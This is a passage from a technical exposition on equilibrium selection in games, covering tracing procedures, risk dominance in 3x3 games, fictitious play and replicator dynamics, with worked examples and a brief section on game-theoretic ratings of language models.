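The path is simple in small games, but larger ones need a systematic method. Van den Elzen and Talman developed one for two-player games in *A procedure for finding Nash equilibria in bi-matrix games* (1991), which can start from any pair of mixed strategies. They later showed in *An algorithmic approach toward the tracing procedure for bi-matrix games* (1999) that this method is equivalent to linear tracing for such games. It follows the players' beliefs rather than their strategies. Each belief is a weighted average of the prior and the opponent's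 actual strategy, with weights 1 − *t* and *t*. The path of beliefs consists of straight lines, and a computer can find where each one ends with a standard step from linear programming.

In the example, each player begins by believing that the other will play A with probability 1/2. Since Row is playing A and Column is playing B, Column's belief rises and Row's falls, both at the same rate. Row's belief needs to fall by only 1/10 to reach Row's threshold of 2/5, while Column's must rise by 3/10 to reach 4/5. Row therefore switches to B first, and both beliefs eventually fall to zero. From the uniform prior, the player whose threshold is closer to 1/2 is always the one who switches.

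With three or more players, expected payoffs involve products of several opponents' probabilities, so the path curves even after this change of variables. Herings and van den Elzen divide the strategy space into small pieces and follow a straight-line approximation through each one. The approximation converges to the true path as the pieces shrink.

Herings and Peeters instead make the path smooth by using a single number for each action. If the number is positive, its square is the action's probability, and if it is negative, its square is the gap between the action's payoff and the best available payoff. One number is enough because players in equilibrium never use an action whose payoff is below the best. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends linear and logarithmic tracing to games in which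 any number of players move in sequence.

Condorelli and Furlan ran linear tracing with code by Bernhard von Stengel, who has worked on these methods with van den Elzen and Talman. Their networks agreed with the linear tracing result in 76% of 3x3 games with several equilibria.

### How hard can it be?

For games with many actions, the path may be extremely long. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium selected by linear tracing is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems.

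Finding *some* equilibrium of a two-player game is also hard, but probably less hard than finding the one that linear tracing selects, because any equilibrium counts as a solution. Both problems resemble a search through an enormous network of separate lines, with a rule for finding the neighbours of any point and a given starting point at the end of one line. Finding some equilibrium is like finding any other end of a line, while finding the one that linear tracing selects is like finding the other end of the line that begins at the starting point. An answer to the first task is easy to check by looking at the point's neighbours. For the second, there seems to be no quick way to check that the proposed end belongs to the right line.

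Similarly, one can check whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium by comparing payoffs, but this does not show whether tracing would reach it. Goldberg and colleagues build games in which the tracing path follows a line of this kind, so finding the equilibrium at the end of the path also gives the end of the line. They first prove the result for a simple starting game in which each player has a dominant action, then extend it to methods that start from a uniform prior. In related constructions, the path reverses direction exponentially many times.

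The theorem concerns the worst case as the number of actions grows. Paths in 2x2 and 3x3 games have few pieces, so the theorem doesn't make those games difficult. But it limits the procedure as a theory of what players will do in large games. Unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast algorithm, no fast method can choose the same equilibrium as linear tracing in every large game, whether a person designed the method or a network learned it.

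### Paths that start from random play

The logit path, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, also begins with uniform probabilities. Each player chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(*λ* × expected payoff), where the expected payoff is calculated against the opponent's actual strategy. When *λ* is 0, payoffs have no influence and everyone plays at random. As *λ* grows, better actions become more likely, and in almost all games a single path leads from random play to one equilibrium. Players on the logit path have correct beliefs but make errors in their choices, whereas players in linear tracing choose exact best replies to beliefs that are wrong along the way.

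Herings and Peeters note that experimenters often use this model because it predicts behaviour well, but that it has a drawback: the equilibrium it selects depends on the units of the payoffs. In the asymmetric game above, the logit path ends at (B, B) with the payoffs in the table. If we multiply Row's payoffs by ten, it ends at (A, A), although every best reply is unchanged and linear tracing still selects (B, B). Larger payoffs make Row respond sooner to small differences, so Row moves towards A while Column is still playing almost at random, and Column then follows. In symmetric 2x2 games, if both players use the same units, neither moves first, and the path ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

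Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, give a rule for another path of this kind. Each player maximises *λ* times their expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of their own probabilities, so play is again uniform when *λ* is 0. Despite the name, this differs from Harsanyi's 1975 procedure, because it has no separate prior and the logarithmic term does not start out small. Dong and Zhang consider games in which players get a positive payoff only if they all choose the same action. With two players and any number of actions, they prove that the path ends at the action with the largest value of

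√(Row's payoff) + √(Column's payoff),

provided that one action is ahead of all the others. The square of this sum is the total payoff plus twice the square root of the product. The rule is therefore a compromise between the utilitarian criterion and risk dominance, since in a 2x2 game of this type the payoffs are also the deviation losses.

The compromise can select an equilibrium that is not risk dominant. Suppose (A, A) gives Row 9 and Column 1, and (B, B) gives Row 4 and Column 3. The products of the payoffs are 9 and 12, so (B, B) is risk dominant. But the sum of the square roots is larger at (A, A), 4 against about 3.7, so the path ends there. This rule also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If Column's payoffs were nine times as large, the sums would be 6 and about 7.2, and the path would end at (B, B).

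With three players, the square-root rule can fail. In Dong and Zhang's example, coordinating on action A gives the players 16, 1 and 1, while coordinating on action B gives each of them 4.41. The square roots sum to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, so the rule favors B, but the path ends at A. The general rule uses an index that depends on all the payoffs for an action, and the indices for A and B differ by less than 1% here. The proof relies on players getting zero when they fail to coordinate, so it doesn't provide a rule for 3x3 games in general.

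### Selecting an equilibrium to rate language models

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a logit-type path to rate language models. Public leaderboards often rate models with Elo scores, which reflect average results, so anyone who submits many similar prompts can raise or lower a model's score. Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king earns more when its model gives the better answer, the rebel when the king's model does worse, and the prompt player when the prompt separates the two models. A model's rating is what the king would earn by picking it while the other players keep to their equilibrium strategies, relative to what the king earns at equilibrium.

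Such a game can have many equilibria with different ratings, so the method must select one. The ordinary logit path is unsuitable because duplicates affect its starting point. If a player has two actions and the second is listed nine times under different names, uniform play gives the first a probability of only 1/10. Linear tracing from the uniform prior has the same weakness. In the stag hunt, listing Stag four times raises its total prior probability to 4/5, above the threshold of 3/4, so both hunters choose Stag. Liu and colleagues solve this by starting from a distribution that treats exact duplicates as one action. They tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the 17, was the judge and also ranked first, and they warn that it may have favoured its own answers. Adding 250 prompts chosen to disadvantage it, many of them duplicates, sharply lowered its Elo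 ranking. It stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500 were added.

They also report that the equilibrium they selected is risk dominant among 128 mixed equilibria of the game. The path produced only that one. They computed the other 127 afterwards for comparison, searching for approximate equilibria whose ratings differed as much as possible. They then assumed that each player at first considers all 128 equally likely and gradually shifts towards those with higher expected payoffs. Under the resulting beliefs, the equilibrium from the path had the highest total expected payoff.

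This is good evidence that the selected equilibrium is safer than the 127 others when players fail to coordinate. But the test differs from Harsanyi and Selten's, which compares equilibria in pairs by tracing from the bicentric prior. The test also leaves out the game's 80 pure equilibria. Liu and colleagues support their choice of path by citing Herings and Peeters's survey for the claim that path-following methods select risk-dominant equilibria in some general settings. In the 2006 version of that survey, linear tracing is the method linked to Harsanyi and Selten's theory, and the logit path is a separate theory of selection.

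## Is there one risk-dominant equilibrium in a 3x3 game?

In a 2x2 game with one risk-dominant equilibrium, the product rule, tracing from the uniform prior and tracing from the bicentric prior all select it. In a 3x3 game, these methods can select different equilibria.

The product rule does not carry over directly to 3x3 games, because it uses each player's loss from switching to the only other action, and here each player has two other actions. An obvious fix is to compare equilibria two at a time, using only the four cells formed by their actions. The earlier stag hunt with a third action, Wait, shows what this comparison leaves out. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only the row player's payoffs.

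| | Stag | Hare | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Wait** | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The four cells for Stag and Hare are the same as in the 2x2 game, so the products are still 1 and 9, in favour of Hare. But suppose a hunter is sure that the other will choose Stag or Hare, and thinks Stag has a probability of 0.6. The expected payoffs are then 2.4 for Stag, 3 for Hare and 3.1 for Wait. A hunter who is unsure which of the two equilibria will be played can therefore do best by choosing Wait, which belongs to neither. The other hunter can work this out, so has to take Wait into account too.

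### The pairwise test

Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance allows for best replies that belong to neither of the two equilibria being compared. As in the 2x2 case, a player gives probability *z* to the first equilibrium and 1 − *z* to the second, and every value of *z* is equally likely. The best reply to each *z* can now be any of the player's actions. The bicentric prior gives each action a probability equal to the share of *z* values for which it is the best reply, and the tracing procedure starts from that prior. If the procedure ends at one of the two equilibria, that equilibrium risk dominates the other; otherwise neither does.

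In the game with Wait, suppose the other hunter plays Stag with probability *z* and Hare otherwise. The expected payoff is 4*z* from Stag, 3 from Hare and 2.5 + *z* from Wait. Hare is the best reply when *z* is below 1/2, Wait when it is between 1/2 and 5/6, and Stag when it is above 5/6. The lengths of these ranges give the bicentric prior, which is 1/2 for Hare, 1/3 for Wait and 1/6 for Stag. Against this prior Stag yields 4/3, Hare 2 and Wait 13/6, so both hunters start by playing Wait.

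(Wait, Wait) is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the path has to leave it. At *t* = 5/11, Stag becomes as good as Wait, and the path splits because the two hunters are in identical positions. On some branches one hunter switches to Stag before the other, and on another both shift gradually. All the branches reach (Stag, Stag) by *t* = 5/8 and stay there. Stag therefore risk dominates Hare in this game, even though the four-cell products favour Hare by 9 to 1.

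### A game where the answers differ

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) gives a symmetric game with three strict equilibria, one for each action. The payoffs are again the row player's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The players get 6 each at (1, 1), 7 at (2, 2) and 8 at (3, 3). The game also has two mixed equilibria, one over actions 1 and 2 and one over actions 2 and 3, and both give each player less than 7. So (3, 3) is payoff dominant.

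(3, 3) also wins the pairwise test against (2, 2). If *z* is the probability that the other player chooses 2 rather than 3, action 1 yields 0, action 2 yields 5 + 2*z* and action 3 yields 8 − 3*z*. Action 3 is the best reply when *z* is below 3/5, so the bicentric prior gives it probability 3/5 and action 2 probability 2/5. Against this prior, action 3 yields 6.8 and action 2 yields 5.8, so both players start at action 3 and stay there. The product rule gives the same result here, by 9 to 4, because action 1 is never a best reply to any mix of 2 and 3.

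Action 3 is also never a best reply when a player is unsure whether the opponent will play 1 or 2. The products for that pair are 1 for (1, 1) and 49 for (2, 2), so (2, 2) risk dominates (1, 1).

The remaining pair is (1, 1) and (3, 3). Let *z* now be the probability of action 1. Action 1 pays 6*z* and action 3 pays 8(1 − *z*), but action 2 pays 5 whatever *z* is. Action 3 is the best reply only when *z* is below 3/8, and action 1 only when *z* is above 5/6. In between, the best reply is action 2, which the player is certain that the other will not choose. This range has length 11/24, so the bicentric prior is

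(1/6, 11/24, 3/8).

Against the prior, action 1 has an expected payoff of 1, action 2 has 71/12 (about 5.9) and action 3 has 127/24 (about 5.3). Both players therefore start at action 2. Because (2, 2) is an equilibrium, the tracing path stays there, and neither of the two equilibria being compared risk-dominates the other. In the 2x2 game formed by only their four cells, (3, 3) would win by 64 to 36.

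The relation is therefore not transitive. (3, 3) dominates (2, 2), and (2, 2) dominates (1, 1), but (3, 3) does not dominate (1, 1).

Tracing once from the uniform prior gives another result. Against an opponent who chooses each action with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 2 for action 1, 17/3 for action 2 and 13/3 for action 3. Both players start with action 2 and stay there, so the procedure selects (2, 2), the equilibrium that loses the pairwise test to (3, 3). A population that makes rare random errors also spends almost all its time at (2, 2).

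The disagreement arises because the test between (2, 2) and (3, 3) gives action 1 zero probability, while the uniform prior gives it 1/3. If the other player chooses action 1, action 2 has a payoff of 5 and action 3 has a payoff of 0. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose 2 or 3 should choose 3 only if the probability of action 1 is below 1/11. It is hard to argue that a player who gives action 1 such a small probability is less reasonable than one who rules it out.

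### When pairwise comparisons form a cycle

Even if one equilibrium risk-dominates the other in every pair, there may be none that risk-dominates all the others. In the following symmetric game, each action pays 3 against itself, 1 against one of the other actions and 0 against the remaining one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

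To compare (1, 1) with (2, 2), suppose the other player chooses 1 with probability *z* and 2 otherwise. Action 1 then yields 1 + 2*z*, action 2 yields 3 − 3*z*, and action 3 yields *z*. Action 1 is the best reply whenever *z* is above 2/5, so the bicentric prior gives it probability 3/5. Against this prior, action 1 yields 11/5, action 2 yields 6/5 and action 3 yields 3/5, so (1, 1) dominates (2, 2). Renaming 1 as 2, 2 as 3, and 3 as 1 leaves the game unchanged, so (2, 2) also dominates (3, 3), and (3, 3) dominates (1, 1).

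Because of such cases, Harsanyi and Selten's full theory needs more than a list of pairwise results. It first requires players to choose every action with at least some tiny probability, solves the resulting game, and lets that probability go to zero. It also simplifies the game, for example by removing dominated actions and merging duplicates. The first candidates come from the smallest sets of actions that players have no reason to leave if they expect the others to stay. A strict pure equilibrium is one such set.

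The theory then compares the candidates by payoff dominance, or by risk dominance where payoff dominance gives no result. It keeps those that are most secure against being dominated by others. If several remain and nothing separates them, the theory replaces them with a single new candidate, found by running the logarithmic tracing procedure from the average of their strategies.

In Young's game, payoff dominance is enough to select (3, 3). Even without payoff dominance, (3, 3) would be the strongest candidate, because it is the only pure equilibrium that no other risk-dominates. In the cyclic game, all three candidates have the same payoffs and none is more secure than another. Their average gives each action probability 1/3, and the logarithmic procedure stays there. The theory therefore selects the equal mixture, which gives each player 4/3, although any of the three pure equilibria would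 give each player 3. A theory that doesn't depend on the names of the actions can't select anything else, but it is hard to believe that people who played this game more than once would keep mixing.

Programming the theory involves further choices. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) compares the choices of people and AI agents with one selected equilibrium in each of 1,500 symmetric games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. The paper describes its selection method as a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure. The program removes equilibria that are worse for both players than another, then those that are not symmetric, and then picks the equilibrium with the lowest "risk-dominance index". Tracing is the last step and is hardly ever needed.

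The index is quite different from the pairwise test. Each of its terms multiplies the probabilities that a strategy gives to two different actions, so it is zero for every pure strategy. If several pure equilibria survive the earlier steps and tie for the lowest index, the program keeps the first one it finds. In the cyclic game, it would keep one of the three pure equilibria, depending on their order in the list, whereas the 1988 theory selects the equal mixture. Comparing people's play with these equilibria therefore mainly tests Manning and Horton's version, and tests the original theory much less.

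### How much confidence does each equilibrium need?

Other generalisations of risk dominance don't use tracing. One is the *p*-dominance of Shin and colleagues. Here *p* is how likely the other player must be to play their part in an equilibrium before a player does best to play theirs. With three actions, the remaining probability can be on either of the other two actions, so *p* has to be high enough for the least favourable case.

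For (3, 3) in Young's game, the least favourable case is that the opponent plays action 3 with probability *p* and action 1 otherwise. Action 3 then pays 8*p* and action 2 pays 5, so *p* must be at least 5/8. For (2, 2), the least favourable case is that the opponent plays action 2 with probability *p* and action 3 otherwise. Action 2 then pays 5 + 2*p* and action 3 pays 8 − 3*p*, so *p* must be at least 3/5. The minimum for (1, 1) is 7/8. (2, 2) therefore requires the least confidence in the opponent's action, but its minimum is only 1/40 below that of (3, 3).

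An equilibrium of a symmetric game is 1/2-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever the other player has at least a 1/2 probability of playing theirs. In a symmetric 2x2 game this is the same as risk dominance, apart from ties. In an asymmetric 2x2 game, each player has their own threshold, which is the lowest such probability that makes their equilibrium action a best reply, and the equilibrium is risk-dominant if the two thresholds add up to less than 1. The same condition can be applied to larger games. An equilibrium that meets it is robust, meaning that if players are very likely to have the payoffs in the table, they can still play the equilibrium almost all the time, whatever they know about the unlikely alternatives.

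At most one equilibrium can be 1/2-dominant, again apart from ties. If there were two, a player who gave each of them probability 1/2 would have two different best replies. But a game may have none. Every minimum is above 1/2 in Young's game and in the cyclic game, where it is 3/5 for each of the three pure equilibria. One could still select the equilibrium with the lowest minimum, which is (2, 2) in Young's game, but the robustness argument no longer supports that choice.

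### Games with a potential

Some games have a potential, which is a single table with one number for each pair of actions. When either player changes action alone, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The two-action stag hunt has a potential of 1 at (Stag, Stag), 3 at (Hare, Hare) and 0 in the other two cells. A hunter who switches from Stag to Hare when the other is hunting hare gains 3, and the potential also rises by 3.

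A natural criterion is to select the cell with the highest potential. This cell is always an equilibrium, because any player who gained by deviating alone would raise the potential above its maximum. In the stag hunt it is (Hare, Hare). Every 2x2 game with two strict equilibria has a potential once we choose suitable units for each player's payoffs, and the highest potential is at the risk-dominant equilibrium if there is one.

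Young's game has no potential. We can check this by going round a loop of four cells, starting where Row plays 1 and Column plays 2. Row gains 7 by moving to 2. Column then loses 2 by moving to 3, Row loses 5 by moving back to 1, and Column gains 5 by moving back to 2. A potential would have to return to its original value when the players return to their starting cell, but these changes add up to 5. Measuring the two players' payoffs in different units does not fix this, because the game is symmetric.

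Larger games usually have no potential. A 3x3 game has one only if its payoffs satisfy several exact equations, and rescaling the players' payoffs can take care of only one of them. If payoffs come from a continuous distribution, as in Condorelli and Furlan's random games, the probability of drawing a game with a potential is zero. Potential maximisation is therefore useful for particular kinds of game, such as those where the players share a goal, but it could not serve as a benchmark for their networks.

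### When do the criteria agree?

If a symmetric game has a 1/2-dominant equilibrium, the pairwise test selects it over every other pure equilibrium. A player who is unsure which of the two equilibria the other player expects will choose the 1/2-dominant action for more than half the values of *z*. The bicentric prior therefore gives that action a probability above one half, so it is the best reply, and the tracing path stays at that equilibrium throughout. If the game also has a potential, the same equilibrium maximizes it. The full 1988 theory may still select a different equilibrium because it applies payoff dominance first, as in the stag hunt.

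Tracing from the uniform prior does not fit into this agreement. Suppose both players always get the same payoff, given by this table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| **C** | 0 | 7 | 6 |

Both players prefer (A, A) to every other outcome. It is 1/2-dominant, since A is a best response whenever the other player chooses A with probability at least 7/16. Because the players' payoffs are identical, the payoff table is also a potential function, and (A, A) maximizes it. Against the uniform prior, however, A has an expected payoff of 11/3 and B has 16/3. Linear tracing from that prior starts at (B, B) and stays there because (B, B) is a strict equilibrium.

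Action C causes this result. No sensible player would choose C, because it is worse than B whatever the other player does, but the uniform prior still gives it a probability of 1/3, and B does well against it. Without C, the expected payoff against the uniform prior would be 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and tracing would select (A, A). Harsanyi and Selten avoid the problem by removing dominated actions before tracing. Condorelli and Furlan found that adding a dominated action for each player in a 2x2 game did not change which equilibrium their networks chose. If networks that choose (A, A) in the smaller game also choose it here, their choice would differ from the one that tracing from the uniform prior selects, and it would be odd to count that against them.

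Another way to extend the 2x2 rule is to pick the action that is the best reply to the largest share of possible beliefs. In Young's game, if we weight all probability distributions over the other player's actions equally, action 2 is the best reply to about 75% of them, action 3 to 22.5% and action 1 to 2%. These shares are also the sizes of the basins of attraction if everyone starts with the same belief and gradually moves it towards the current best reply.

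The basins may be very different under other learning rules. In *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, Golman and Page (2009) show that many rules produce the same basins in symmetric 2x2 games. They also construct symmetric 3x3 games where the basins under best-response learning have almost no overlap with those under replicator dynamics, in which strategies spread according to their success. A criterion based on basins therefore has to specify a learning rule.

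The criteria give the following results in the three games.

| Criterion | Young's game | Cyclic game | Common-payoff game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 3 | none | A |
| Pairwise test | 3 beats 2, 2 beats 1, no winner between 1 and 3 | 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1 | A |
| Full 1988 theory | 3 | equal mixture | A |
| Tracing from the uniform prior | 2 | equal mixture, in the logarithmic version | B |
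| Best reply to most beliefs | 2 | three-way tie | B |
| 1/2-dominance | none | none | A |
| Highest potential | no potential | no potential | A |

"The risk-dominant equilibrium of a 3x3 game" therefore has no definite meaning until we name a procedure and, if the procedure is tracing, a prior. Condorelli and Furlan use the term for the outcome of linear tracing, but their main text does not name the prior. In Young's game, a network that plays 2 agrees with tracing from the uniform prior but disagrees with the full 1988 theory, and the reverse is true of a network that plays 3. The 76% agreement in 3x3 games measures how often the networks match one procedure, and another that could equally be called risk dominance could give a higher or lower figure for the same networks.

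## How does a learner's starting belief decide where it ends?

The tracing procedure describes players who revise their beliefs before they act. Suppose instead that two players repeat the same game, make no random errors, and learn only from each other's past actions. The best-known rule for such players is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. A player using it assumes the opponent draws every action from one fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and plays the best reply to that estimate.

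Before the first round there are no frequencies, so the player needs a prior. Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues (1990), in *A Learning Process for Games*, give the prior a weight *w*, which works like *w* rounds of imaginary observations. After *T* real rounds, the player's belief is

(1 − *t*) × prior + *t* × observed frequencies, where *t* = *T*/(*w* + *T*).

This looks very much like the formula for tracing, and *t* again rises from 0 towards 1.

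### A heavy prior reproduces tracing

The asymmetric game from the earlier sections has payoffs of 3, 1 at (A, A), 2, 4 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere. The thresholds for playing A are 2/5 for Row and 4/5 for Column.

If both players start from the uniform prior with a weight of 100, Row plays A and Column plays B at first. After *T* rounds, Row's belief that Column will play A has dropped to 50/(100 + *T*), and Column's belief that Row will play A has risen to (50 + *T*)/(100 + *T*). Row reaches its threshold after 25 rounds, when *t* is 25/125, or 1/5. Column would need 150 rounds, when *t* would be 3/5. Row therefore switches to B first, and both play B from then on. The values 1/5 and 3/5 are the switching times in linear tracing.

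Linear tracing and fictitious play match in a 2x2 game because each player has only two actions. In tracing, *t* multiplies the opponent's current strategy, while in fictitious play it multiplies the average of the opponent's past actions. Until someone switches, the opponent has played only one action, so the current strategy and the average are the same. If one player then switches alone, the players are at a strict equilibrium, and each further round makes them surer that the other will keep playing it.

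The match is less exact when the prior has little weight, because a single round can then move both players' beliefs past their thresholds. Suppose Row initially expects Column to play A with probability 0.9, and Column expects Row to play A with probability 0.7. Tracing ends at (A, A), since Column switches at *t* = 1/3 and Row would switch only at 5/9. Fictitious play with a prior weight of 1 also ends there, with both players choosing A from the second round, but with a weight of 1/2 it does not.

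| Round | Row's belief that Column plays A | Column's belief that Row plays A | Row, Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | B, A |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.54 | A, B |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.67 | A, B |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.74 | B, B |

The players miss each other four times and then settle on B.

Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues (1994) prove in *Learning, tracing, and risk dominance* that the process converges in 2x2 games for every prior and every weight. As the weight increases, the prior determines the selected equilibrium in almost the same way as in tracing. At any finite weight, a few priors can still have two switching times so close together that both fall within one round.

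In this game, tracing ends at (A, A) from 22.5% of all pairs of priors. Fictitious play with a prior weight below 1/3 ends there from only 12% of them, those where both players want A from the start. Giving the prior little weight therefore favors the risk-dominant equilibrium. While the players fail to coordinate, exactly one of them plays A in each round, so the two observed frequencies of A add up to 1. As the prior's influence fades, the sum of the players' beliefs approaches 1 too. Both players want A only if their beliefs are above 2/5 and 4/5 respectively, which requires a sum above 6/5, so coordinating on A becomes harder the longer they fail to coordinate.

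If the prior is uniform, the beliefs add up to 1 from the beginning, and the players can never coordinate on A after starting apart. The same argument works for any 2x2 game with a risk-dominant equilibrium, because the thresholds for the other equilibrium add up to more than 1. So, apart from ties, fictitious play from the uniform prior selects the risk-dominant equilibrium whatever the prior's weight.

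This result depends on the uniform prior. In *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Sela and Herreiner (1997) find a mistake in a 1994 paper by Li that claimed to prove fictitious play always ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. The claim can't be right either, since two players who both start by expecting A with probability 0.9 can play A forever even when B is risk-dominant.

### Beliefs can settle while play does not

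In these theorems, convergence means that beliefs converge, which doesn't guarantee that players earn the equilibrium payoffs. In the meeting game, where two people have different favourite places and get nothing if they miss each other, the thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. Starting from the uniform prior, each goes to their own favourite place until both switch to the other's favourite at the same moment, then both switch back, and so on. Their beliefs approach the mixed equilibrium, which would give each of them an average of 2/3 per round, but they miss each other every round and get nothing.

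Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps raised this objection to fictitious play. In *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992) accept it for repeated play, but not for a player who imagines the rounds before playing a game once. Two such players would stop thinking at unrelated moments, so their choices would not be synchronised. The mixed equilibrium is then an outside observer's forecast of each player's choice, even though neither player randomizes.

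Sela and Herreiner show that in almost every 2x2 game with two strict equilibria, players who play repeatedly eventually coordinate and stay coordinated, provided they choose each of their best replies with positive probability when indifferent. Their proof excludes games in which the thresholds add up to exactly 1, which are the games with no risk-dominant equilibrium.

Two players with short memories may never coordinate. Suppose Row and Column in the asymmetric game remember only the last two rounds. They can then repeat a three-round cycle forever, playing (A, B) twice and (B, A) once, because Row plays A if either of the two actions it remembers is A, while Column plays A only if both are. Sela and Herreiner prove that for any fixed memory length, this failure is possible in a range of games, not just in isolated cases. If one player has unlimited memory and the other has limited memory,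 they coordinate with probability 1 in every such 2x2 game.

### With three actions, old observations matter

In games of any size, if the beliefs in fictitious play converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. This is because an action that keeps a positive share of play in the long run must have been a best reply infinitely often. Payoffs change continuously with beliefs, so the action is also a best reply to the limiting beliefs.

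But with three actions the beliefs may not converge. In a 3x3 game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to be one step ahead of Row in the order 1, 2, 3, 1. The players cycle through the actions, repeating each one for longer and longer before switching, so the frequencies never settle. Ulrich Berger notes that even chaotic behaviour is possible with three or more actions. Linear tracing has to end at an equilibrium, and Shapley's game has only one, in which both players play each action with probability 1/3.

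Even when fictitious play converges, putting a lot of weight on the prior no longer guarantees that it reaches the equilibrium selected by linear tracing. This game has two strict equilibria, (2, 2) and (3, 3).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10, 0 | 14, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **2** | 0, 6 | 16, 12 | 2, 0 |
| **3** | 9, 10 | 0, 0 | 3, 11 |

Both players' best reply to the uniform prior is action 1. With a prior weight of 100, Column switches to action 3 after about 50 rounds. Linear tracing also predicts this switch, at *t* = 1/3. Row's next action depends on what Row remembers.

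In tracing, Column's earlier play no longer counts. Row compares its actions against the prior and Column's new action, and switches from action 1 to action 2 at *t* = 1/2, when action 2 becomes the first to match action 1's expected payoff. Column then switches to 2 as well, and the path ends at (2, 2).

In fictitious play, Row still remembers about 50 rounds in which Column played 1. In each of them, action 3 would have earned 9 and action 2 nothing. After about 150 more rounds, action 3 overtakes action 1 before action 2 does, and the players stay at (3, 3). A heavier prior doesn't change this outcome, because it lengthens both phases in proportion. The theorem of Hendon and colleagues therefore does not extend directly to 3x3 games, where fictitious play and tracing may select different equilibria even from the same prior.

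### Populations that copy success

In the replicator dynamic there are no beliefs. Each role in the game has a large population, and the share of an action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two actions, the share *x* of A changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff of A − payoff of B).

The initial shares now serve as the prior. An action that starts with a share of zero can never appear, because there is nobody to copy it from.

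In a symmetric 2x2 game with a single population, the population moves towards A if the share playing A is above the threshold and towards B if it is below. In the stag hunt the threshold for Stag is 3/4, so the basin of (Hare, Hare) covers three quarters of the starting points. The risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin in such games, so a population that starts with equal shares moves towards it.

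With separate populations for Row and Column, the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one that the populations reach from equal shares, and the one with the largest basin are not always the same. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, prove that an equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and reached from equal shares also has the largest basin. Zhang (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, adds that the equilibrium with the largest basin is always risk-dominant, reached from equal shares, or both. These results assume two strict equilibria and no mutation or other noise.

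What separates the three is how much each player has at stake, meaning the sum *u* + *v* of that player's two deviation losses. If the stakes are equal, all three equilibria are the same. Otherwise they may differ, because larger payoff differences make a population adapt faster. When the two players have different best replies to a 50-50 opponent, Zhang's formula for the path from equal shares amounts to computing, for each player,

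(*u* + *v*) × [ln 2 + *θ* ln *θ* + (1 − *θ*) ln(1 − *θ*)],

where *θ* is the player's threshold. The bracket is zero for a threshold of 1/2 and grows as the threshold moves away from it. The player with the larger number gets the equilibrium that their own 50-50 test favours.

In the asymmetric game, both players have 5 at stake. Row's number is 0.10 and Column's is 0.96, so the populations go to (B, B), as in tracing. If we multiply Row's payoffs by ten, Row's number becomes 1.01 and the populations go to (A, A), although (B, B) is still risk dominant. The outcome switches at a factor of about 9.6.

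In Zhang's example, Row gets 4 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B), while Column gets 3.5 and 1.5. The equilibrium (A, A) is risk dominant, has the larger basin of attraction and attracts populations that start with equal shares of A and B. If Column's payoffs are cut to 0.7 and 0.3, (A, A) is still risk dominant, but (B, B) now has the larger basin and attracts the populations from equal shares. The cut leaves best replies unchanged but makes Column's population adapt five times more slowly.

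When both thresholds are fairly close to 1/2, the player whose threshold has the larger product of its distance from 1/2 and the square root of that player's stake approximately determines which equilibrium is selected. In the asymmetric game the distances are 0.1 for Row and 0.3 for Column, so Row's stake would have to be more than nine times Column's to change the outcome. Zhang derives the same approximation for the equilibrium with the largest basin and for paths of the logit type, under six different assumptions about the noise in players' choices. Risk dominance compares only the distances, so these processes agree with it when the stakes are similar. Only a rather large difference in stakes overturns a clear difference in thresholds.

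Starting points matter less if the population is spread out in space. In his lecture slides *Equilibrium Selection*, Hofbauer considers players on a line who interact with their neighbours, copy successful players and move at random. If everyone to the left of some region starts with one action of a symmetric 2x2 game and everyone to the right of it starts with the other, the risk-dominant action gradually takes over the whole line.

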